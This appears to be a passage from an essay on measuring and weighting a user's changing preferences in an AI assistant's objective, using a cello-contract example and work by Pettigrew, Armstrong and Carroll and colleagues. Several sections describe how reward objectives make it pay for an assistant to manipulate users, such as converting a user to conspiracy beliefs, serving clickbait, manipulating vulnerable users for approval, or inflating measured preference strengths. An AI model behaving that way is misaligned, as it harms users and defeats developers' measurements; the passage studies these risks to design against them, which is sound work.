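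Peitler and Schlag argue for considering other options anyway. In their example, four of five children prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y cures. If the planner considers only x and y, the zero-one rule gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1, so it picks x and the fifth child dies so that the others can each have one more toy. If the planner also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy makes up only a small part of each of their ranges, perhaps 0.001. The totals become 4 for x and about 5 for y, so the rule picks y.

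The example shows that a wide range of options can give the right answer where a narrow one fails badly, because we already believe that death is about equally bad for each child. Mara's assistant would need a similar belief about her two selves, such as that losing a close friend would be equally bad for her tonight and in a year. That is more plausible than assuming that the best and worst ways to spend an evening matter equally to both, but with such a wide range, any error in placing practice and free evenings on the scale would be important.

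Peitler and Schlag prove that versions of the rule follow from treating people impartially, respecting unanimous preferences and slightly relaxing two of Arrow's requirements. They also apply it to one person's successive selves. Suppose Mara has $1 to spend tonight or next year, and tonight she values a dollar of later spending half as much as a dollar of spending now. Next year she will care only about what she spends then. Each self's best result gets a utility of 1, so spending the dollar tonight scores 1 in total and saving it scores 1.5. Under the rule, she should save the whole dollar, because both selves benefit from later spending and only one benefits from spending tonight. Peitler and Schlag note that this result assumes people don't care about their past consumption, and they leave open whether that is plausible.

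Developers can equalize the spread of people's answers instead of their range, as Whitfill and Slocum did with their labelers' dollar values. The spread is less sensitive to a single extreme option. Equalizing it makes sense when labelers use numbers differently, for instance if one is generous with imaginary money. But if Mara comes to care half as much about everything, her answers will have half the spread, and dividing by it will cancel the change, so the assistant would report that her preferences are as strong as before.

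### Intervals that Mara matches herself

Pettigrew thinks the person choosing can supply the missing comparison, and he considers several ways to ask for it. One, suggested by the economist John Harsanyi, is to have someone imagine being each of the people involved. Using this method, Mara would judge whether it is better to be her present self with free evenings or her later self with a practice contract. Pettigrew doubts that people can always do this, because the hardest decisions involve future selves who are difficult to imagine being.

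Another method, which the philosopher Jacob Ross developed for comparing moral theories, looks for two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Pettigrew argues that there may be none. Suppose Aneri expects to value conformity more if she joins the police. Even the value she gives to eating chocolate ice cream may change, because a full description of that outcome includes her job, and its value to her depends on the job. If the description leaves the job out, the value may still change, because she values the ice cream according to the jobs she thinks she might have, and once she is a happy police officer, she knows which one she has.

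The *difference* in value between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, with everything else equal, may stay the same over time. That is enough to fix a common unit, and the assistant assumes this kind of stability when it uses tea and coffee as a reference question. Asking about several unrelated things would make the assumption safer. If Mara's log-odds for tea over coffee, trains over buses and baths over showers all halve in a year, a change in how noisy her choices are is a more likely explanation than three separate changes of taste. She may also have come to care less about everything, which these questions couldn't rule out.

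Pettigrew's own proposal is the matching intervals solution. Mara compares a change in how much she values one outcome with a difference between two outcomes that she can judge now. Suppose her present self has utility 10 for practice, 6 for a split week and 4 for free evenings, and she makes two judgements:

1. "Free evenings will gain as much value for me as practice now has over free evenings." The gain is 6, so her later utility for free evenings is 10.
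2. "Practice will lose twice as much value for me as it now has over a split week." The loss is 8, so her later utility for practice is 2.

Her later preference for free evenings therefore has a strength of 8, compared with 6 for her present preference for practice. If next year's choices put her later utilities at 5 and 1 on their own scale, that difference of 4 corresponds to 8 present units, so one later unit counts as much as two present ones.

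The answer is sensitive to small errors. Since Mara's preference reverses, its later strength equals the gain plus the loss minus its present strength, or 6 + 8 − 6 = 8. If she underestimates both changes by a quarter, the result is 4.5 + 6 − 6 = 4.5. Her later preference then looks weaker than her present one of 6, and the assistant should sign instead of declining. People who project their present tastes forward make this kind of mistake. Asking her again next year would avoid a forecast, but she would have to remember how much she used to love the cello.

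The method may look circular because it is supposed to let Mara compare her present and later utilities, but she already has to compare them to say how much value free evenings will gain.

The best reply is that the method measures comparisons between selves rather than defining them. If desires have real intensities, as Pettigrew believes, a person might recognize that one has grown by about a certain amount, much as she can tell without a thermometer that a room has become warmer. Two such judgements are enough to fix the scale's unit and zero, so any further judgement is a test. For example, suppose other evidence puts the split week five eighths of the way from practice to free evenings for Mara's later self, which gives it a utility of 7 on the scale. She should then agree that a split week will be worth slightly more to her in a year than it is now. If she strongly disagrees, at least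 one of her judgements is wrong.

This reply answers the claim that the method is useless, but it won't convince someone who denies that there is any fact about whether one self wants something more than another self does. The test also can't detect a uniform error. If Mara imagines every later preference at half its true strength, her judgements can all be consistent with one another and still give the wrong exchange rate.

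### Trade-offs that she already makes

The assistant could also infer an exchange rate from how Mara balances her preferences in practice. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that an AI should copy the trade-offs people make instead of deciding in advance how they ought to make them. The AI would consider situations that satisfy each preference to different degrees, estimate how the person would trade one preference against another in each, and fit a general formula to those estimates, smoothing out some of the noise. The person's preferences about their own preferences (meta-preferences) would limit what the formula could recommend in unfamiliar situations.

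Mara trades present wants against later ones whenever she saves money or goes to bed early. Suppose the assistant finds that she will give up one unit of what she wants tonight only if her later self gains at least two units, each measured on its own date's scale. In Pettigrew's weighted sum, this means that

later weight × exchange rate × 2 = present weight × 1.

One later unit equals half a present unit if her two selves have equal weights, or a whole present unit if her present self has twice the weight of her later self. More observations of the same kind would help estimate the product of weight and exchange rate more precisely, but they couldn't separate the two.

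Her meta-preferences could help. If she says that next year should matter as much to her as this year, the assistant can set the weights equal and conclude that the exchange rate is one half. But she may be stating an ideal that she doesn't live up to, as people who believe they should save equally for the future often do. The assistant would then mistake her impatience for a difference in the strength of her preferences. She also makes all these trade-offs now, so they depend on her guesses about her later preferences, and she may underestimate how much she will change.

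Armstrong's approach allows the rate to vary. He first imagined adding up preferences in fixed proportions, then suggested a smooth minimum, a formula in which the least satisfied preference counts most. Under the smooth minimum, a fifth evening of practice would count for little if her later self had no free evenings. This may be closer to how people balance their wants, but it requires more measurement, because the assistant has to compare how well off each self is as well as how much each would gain or lose.

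### When a shared unit is not enough

Economists use "level" to mean a self's total utility for an outcome. Comparing levels between selves requires a shared zero as well as a shared unit. Evaluating the original contract doesn't require comparing levels, because Mara expects the same later self whether or not the assistant signs.

Mara would need a shared zero, as Aneri does, if signing the contract kept her love of the cello alive and so determined which later self she became. Suppose Mara's later self will value practice at 9 if the assistant signs, and a different later self will value free evenings at 10 if it declines. Her present self still values practice at 10 and free evenings at 4. With equal weights, signing scores (10 + 9)/2, or 9.5, and declining scores (4 + 10)/2, or 7, so the assistant should sign. Adding 6 to every utility of the self who gave up the cello would not change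 her choices or the sums she would pay, but it would raise the score for declining to (4 + 16)/2, or 10, and the assistant should then decline.

Choice frequencies and payments depend only on utility differences, so they give no information about this constant. The same is true of response times in the drift-diffusion model. In the race model described earlier, people also decide faster when both options are better, so response times would give some information about utility levels. However, that model predicted choices poorly.

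Uncertainty about the later self creates this problem only if the decision changes the probabilities. Suppose Mara has a 30% chance of still loving the cello next year, whether or not the assistant signs. Adding a constant k to the cello-loving self's utilities then raises the expected score of both options equally. If signing raises the chance to 60%, the constant adds 0.6k to the later self's expected utility when the assistant signs and 0.3k when it declines. With equal weights on the present and later selves, this shifts the comparison between the two options by 0.15k. The more the assistant's decision affects what Mara becomes, the more precisely it needs to set the zero.

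Only some of the methods provide a zero. Just-noticeable differences don't, and Argenziano and Gilboa count this as an advantage, because nobody has to assume that misery or bliss means the same thing to everyone. Ng is willing to compare such levels. The zero-one rule sets the zero at every self's worst option, which assumes those options are equally bad. Matching intervals gets a zero from Mara's own judgements. She could match each of her two possible later selves to her present self, which would put all three on one scale even though the two later selves will never both exist.

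Baumann argues that no common scale is available for the most important choices. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and expects to be glad of whichever choice she makes. Each possible later self would judge her life against a different range of options, so a satisfaction score of 0.8 for one means something different from 0.8 for the other. He thinks comparing their happiness is no easier, because people's capacity for happiness also varies. He concludes that there may be no fact about which choice is best for her.

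This is a strong objection to the zero-one rule, but a weaker one to judgements that don't depend on a range, such as Mara's matched intervals. Baumann also excludes comparisons between an earlier self and a later one who will both exist, so his argument doesn't apply to the original contract. He accepts that some comparisons between possible selves are still easy. For example, he would be miserable in the French Foreign Legion and fine if he stayed a civilian. If signing would leave Mara resentful every evening and declining would leave her content, the assistant could choose between those futures without an exact zero.

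## Using the measurements in an assistant's objective

An assistant also needs an objective, the quantity it tries to maximize. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift constantly, while a reward model compresses them into a single scoring function. If the assistant maximizes one fixed score, whoever chose that score has also chosen which of Mara's selves the assistant serves. This choice matters even more when the assistant can change what she wants, for instance by choosing what she reads and which plans to remind her about.

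*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of sequential decisions to cover this case. In the standard model, called a Markov decision process, a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The same reward function scores every step, and the system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest total reward.

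In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the user also has a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same evening can have several scores. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If no policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and a designer has to choose which reward function's scores count.

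### Eight objectives and whose scores they use

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. We apply them to Mara using the strengths the assistant got by correcting for her caution, which are 1.0 for practice tonight and 0.6 for free evenings in a year. We treat the contract as two steps, one per year, and assume each strength applies to a year of evenings, whichever year it is. The exchange rate, k, is in present units per later unit.

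| Objective | Whose scores count | Needs an exchange rate? | Mara's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score comes from the self at that step | Yes | Sign if k is below 1.67 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score comes from the self she would have been without the assistant | Yes | Sign if k is below 1.67 |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Yes | Sign if k is below 1.67 |
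| Final reward | The last self scores every step | Yes, if the assistant affects who comes last | Decline |
| Initial reward | The first self scores every step | No | Sign |
| Privileged reward | One self, picked by the designer, scores every step | No | Depends on the pick |
| Myopic reward | The current self scores the next step only | No | Sign |
| ParetoUD | Every self must score the whole plan at least as high as inaction | No | Decline |

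The first three agree because Mara expects the same later self whether or not the assistant signs. Final reward is harder to classify. A single self gives all the scores within any one plan, but if two plans end with different selves, the assistant has to compare one self's total with another's.

Pettigrew's weighted sum, which is not one of the eight, counts every self's preferences about the whole outcome. Real-time reward counts each self's preferences only about her own time, so tonight's Mara has no say over next year's evenings. The two methods give the same break-even rate here only because each self cares equally about both years.

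Existing systems resemble some of these objectives. A recommender system that learns to maximize clicks over time uses something like real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Learning a user's reward function first and then training a system on it for long conversations is closer to initial reward. Standard training on human feedback resembles final reward, since people judge a response after it has affected them.

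### How the exchange rate decides when manipulation pays

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who initially doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step the assistant either shows him some, which makes him a believer from the next step on, or does nothing, which returns him to his original views. He scores being shown the content at −100 before he becomes a believer and at +100 afterwards.

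Under real-time reward, converting Bob gives a reward of -100 at the first step and 100 at every later step, for a total of 0 over two steps and 100 over three. Converting him is therefore the best policy whenever the horizon, the number of steps the assistant plans for, exceeds 2.

This calculation counts a point from the converted Bob as equal to a point from the original one. If a converted point counts for k original points, the total over H steps is

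−100 + 100k(H − 1).

If doing nothing scores 0, conversion scores higher when H is greater than 1 + 1/k. When k is one tenth, H must be more than 11 steps. The comparison also depends on how much Bob likes being left alone. In a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, doing nothing scores 10 per step.

| A converted point counts for | Conversion pays if doing nothing scores 0 | Conversion pays if doing nothing scores 10 |
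|---|---|---|
| 1 original point | Beyond 2 steps | Beyond 2 steps |
| 1/2 | Beyond 3 steps | Beyond 3 steps |
| 1/5 | Beyond 6 steps | Beyond 12 steps |
| 1/10 | Beyond 11 steps | Never |

In the last case, each step after conversion is worth the same 10 points Bob would have had anyway, so the assistant never recovers the initial loss. An assistant planning 10 steps ahead would convert him if the units were equal and leave him alone if one were a tenth of the other, even though Bob's behavior would be the same in both cases.

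Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two selves and a one-way change. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, real-time reward makes the change optimal once the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon still leaves some bad incentives. A recommender that optimizes only the next step will serve clickbait, because clickbait gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later.

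A wrong zero can distort the objective even when the units match. In another of their examples, the user's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. But over three steps, the reward for leaving her alone totals 15, while the reward for influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. Real-time reward favors influence that both selves reject because the influenced self's scores are all 20 points higher. Her choices and payments can't show whether those 20 points reflect a real difference between the two selves.

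Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's. She is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energized, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would accept nudging Diana but not converting Bob. Even with a correct scale, an objective that uses only these numbers can't treat the two cases differently if the exchange rate is the same for both.

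### The price of avoiding an exchange rate

Judging outcomes by Bob's initial preferences removes the assistant's reward for turning him into a believer in conspiracies. But if he already believes in them when the assistant first learns his preferences, initial reward makes it optimal to keep showing them to him, and to convert him again if he drifts away. Retraining on his newer preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises a similar objection to resolute choice, the rule that a person should make the best plan by her present preferences and then follow it exactly. This rule seems to make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them.

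An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also push the user away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant encourages him to write. He comes to hate life as a poet and scores it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

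With privileged reward, the designer has to say which self is right. Choosing the self that the user would prefer to be is appealing, but Pettigrew points out that these higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones. Mara may prefer tonight to be someone who loves the cello, but be happy next year to be someone who doesn't.

Myopic reward loses the benefits of planning and still permits clickbait. It is also hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A video recommender may choose one video at a time, but if developers train it to predict total viewing time for the session and retrain it repeatedly, it can end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

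ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) lets the assistant act without choosing which of the user's possible future selves to serve. A policy qualifies if every possible self scores it at least as high as inaction. The assistant then chooses a qualifying policy that it can't improve for one self without making another worse off. It never compares one self's scores with another's. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's possible selves disagree about which career is better, but all rank staying stuck last, so the assistant may encourage either career.

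Such agreement is rare when preferences conflict. For Bob and Diana, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies, so Diana never gets a nudge. Mara's later self would score signing below declining, so the assistant would have to decline however much she loved the cello tonight. The answer also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If she already had the room and the contract renewed automatically, doing nothing would mean keeping it, and her present self's objection would stop the assistant from cancelling. Doing nothing is also the only optimal policy under constrained real-time reward in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, even though that objective still needs an exchange rate.

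*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction often in practice, because inaction always passes its test. The paper instead proposes allowing influence within limits. One limit caps the conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as her short-term wants and long-term values. Another caps how dissatisfied her final self may be with what happened.

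The proposal is a sketch that doesn't specify how to measure this dissatisfaction or how much to tolerate. It also still has the problem of units. If the assistant measured dissatisfaction from Mara's choices, she would look less dissatisfied in a year when she answered more carelessly, and the assistant could stay within the limit without treating her any better.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose behavior changes because she is still learning how to get what she wants. A system estimates her reward function from her actions, and that function stays fixed while she improves. An assistant built on this model would need no exchange rate, because it would have only one set of preferences to serve. This would work well if Mara stopped practising the cello in the evening because she had found that she plays better in the morning, but the assistant would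 misinterpret her behavior if she had stopped caring about the cello.

### Raising the measurement without raising the value

Suppose a developer rewards the assistant in proportion to the measured strength of the preferences it satisfies. The assistant can then get more reward by giving Mara something she values more, or by changing how she answers. The second possibility is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

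Suppose the assistant keeps her evenings free next year, when her drift towards free evenings is 0.6. If it gets her to answer more carefully and her barrier rises from 1 to 2, a reward based on her log-odds doubles, even though the evenings are worth no more to her. An assistant rewarded for the ratio of choices to times would instead gain by hurrying her.

| Measurement | What raises it | How an assistant might do it |
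|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of choices | More caution or consistency | Remind her of her earlier answers |
| Mean choice divided by mean time | Less caution | Put a countdown on the screen |
| Drift from choices and times combined | Less noise in the evidence | Persuade her to adopt a rule such as "no practice on weekdays" |
| Willingness to pay | A lower value for each dollar | Show her savings balance before asking |

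Combining choices and response times cancels the effect of caution, but an assistant could still manipulate the measurement. Halving the noise in her evidence would raise her measured drift from 0.6 to 1.2, above the 1.0 of her present self. An assistant that found free evenings easier to provide than practice rooms could therefore make the measurements favor free evenings by making her more decided.

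In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described training an already safety-trained language model to get thumbs-up from users. The reward rose, but in rare cases the model behaved manipulatively towards vulnerable users, such as one whose stored profile mentioned a meth addiction. Carroll and colleagues interpret flattery by chatbots similarly, as a way of winning a rater's approval without giving a better answer.

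*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes over-optimization as the main risk of learned rewards. Even if a reward model is accurate on the comparisons people made, a system can find behavior those comparisons didn't cover that scores highly but serves people worse. Collecting new comparisons can reduce the mismatch, but if the assistant has already changed how Mara answers, her new answers will include that change. These cases make the danger more plausible, though they don't involve response times or estimates of drift.

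Developers can reduce the incentive by measuring preference strengths in sessions the assistant doesn't control, then holding those measurements fixed while it plans. Natural shifts reward similarly scores outcomes by the preferences Mara would have had without the assistant. After a year with the assistant, nobody can observe those preferences, so developers would have to estimate them from her earlier answers or from similar people who don't use an assistant. Natural shifts reward also gives the assistant no credit for helping her develop better preferences than she would have reached alone.

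Users can inflate the numbers too. Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that the original Bob should make his −100 more negative as the horizon grows, so that conversion is never worthwhile. But if he may do that, the converted Bob may raise his own score in response, and the two can keep escalating without limit. This is a reason to estimate the strength of Mara's preferences from ordinary decisions about her evenings rather than from answers she gives to settle the contract.

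### The break-even exchange rate

The assistant doesn't need to know the exchange rate exactly. It needs to know whether the rate is above or below the point at which the decision changes. For Mara's contract, that point is

break-even rate = (present weight × present strength) / (later weight × later strength).

In this example, the present preference has a strength of 1.0, the later preference for free evenings has a strength of 0.6, and the two have equal weights. Free evenings score higher only if one unit of later strength counts for more than 1.67 units of present strength.

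The assistant should report each strength with its standard error. If both standard errors are 0.1, the 95% range for the break-even rate is about 1.2 to 2.6. Reaching that precision takes about 130 timed choices tonight and about 36 next year, when Mara's slower answers each carry more information, provided the model is right and the barriers are known. But tonight the later strength is only a forecast. If its standard error is 0.2, the range widens to about 0.96 to 4.9. A systematic error, such as projection bias, could shift the whole range.

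The assistant should also state the weights, because changing them can reverse the decision without any new evidence.

| Present weight : later weight | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 3.33 |
| 1 : 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.83 |

These weights are an ethical choice, and the assistant should attach them to dates. If it instead gives double weight to whichever self is present, it will favor tonight's Mara when it signs the contract and next year's Mara when it reviews it.

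Pitis (2023) shows in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, combining several objectives means taking a weighted sum of their values. If the objectives discount the future at different rates, an agent pursuing that sum can't consistently keep to its own plans unless its rewards depend on what has already happened.

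His example is someone who chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so she plays today. Tomorrow she faces the same calculation and plays again. She ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00.

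Keeping the original discounts solves the problem. With the discounts set on the first day, starting work on the second day adds 2.70, while playing once more and then working adds 2.68. The assistant has to remember that the first day has passed and calculate from there. Similarly, Mara's assistant should record the weights it used tonight and apply them to the same selves next year, unless she has a reason to revise them.

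### When to act, ask or keep the choice open

Suppose reference questions and other checks give an exchange rate between 0.8 and 1.1, and the break-even rate is between 1.2 and 2.6. Signing is then the better choice for every pair of values in those ranges. The assistant can act on that result if Mara has agreed to equal weights and signing won't change which later self she becomes. It doesn't need to interrupt her for a small decision, such as booking one practice session, but it should show her the calculation before committing her to a two-year contract.

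When the result depends on the weights, the assistant should ask her about them. With double weight on the later self, the break-even rate is 0.83, which is inside the plausible range. More timed choices wouldn't settle the weights. The assistant should ask "Should what you want next year count as much as what you want tonight?" rather than "Do you want the practice room?", which would only measure tonight's preference. It should also ask about anything she may know that would narrow the forecast, such as whether she plans to join an orchestra.

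If the ranges still overlap after she answers, the assistant should look for a choice that it can undo. Another music school might rent by the evening at a higher price. Let c be the extra cost for the first year, measured in present units, and count each self's view of only her own year, as real-time reward does. Compared with declining, the options are worth:

- signing: 1.0 − 0.6k
- renting by the evening for the first year and then stopping: 1.0 − c

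If c is 0.3, renting by the evening is better than declining, and it is better than signing whenever k is above 0.5. The assistant then only has to establish that a later unit counts for more than half a present one, which is much easier than determining whether the rate is above or below 1.67. It can also measure Mara's preferences again before the second year, and she can keep the room if she still loves the cello.

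Asking the user matters most when the assistant's action would change their preferences, as it does with Bob. The break-even rate isn't enough in such cases, because the result also depends on a shared zero. The assistant should ask before it acts, while the user still has their current preferences and can refuse.
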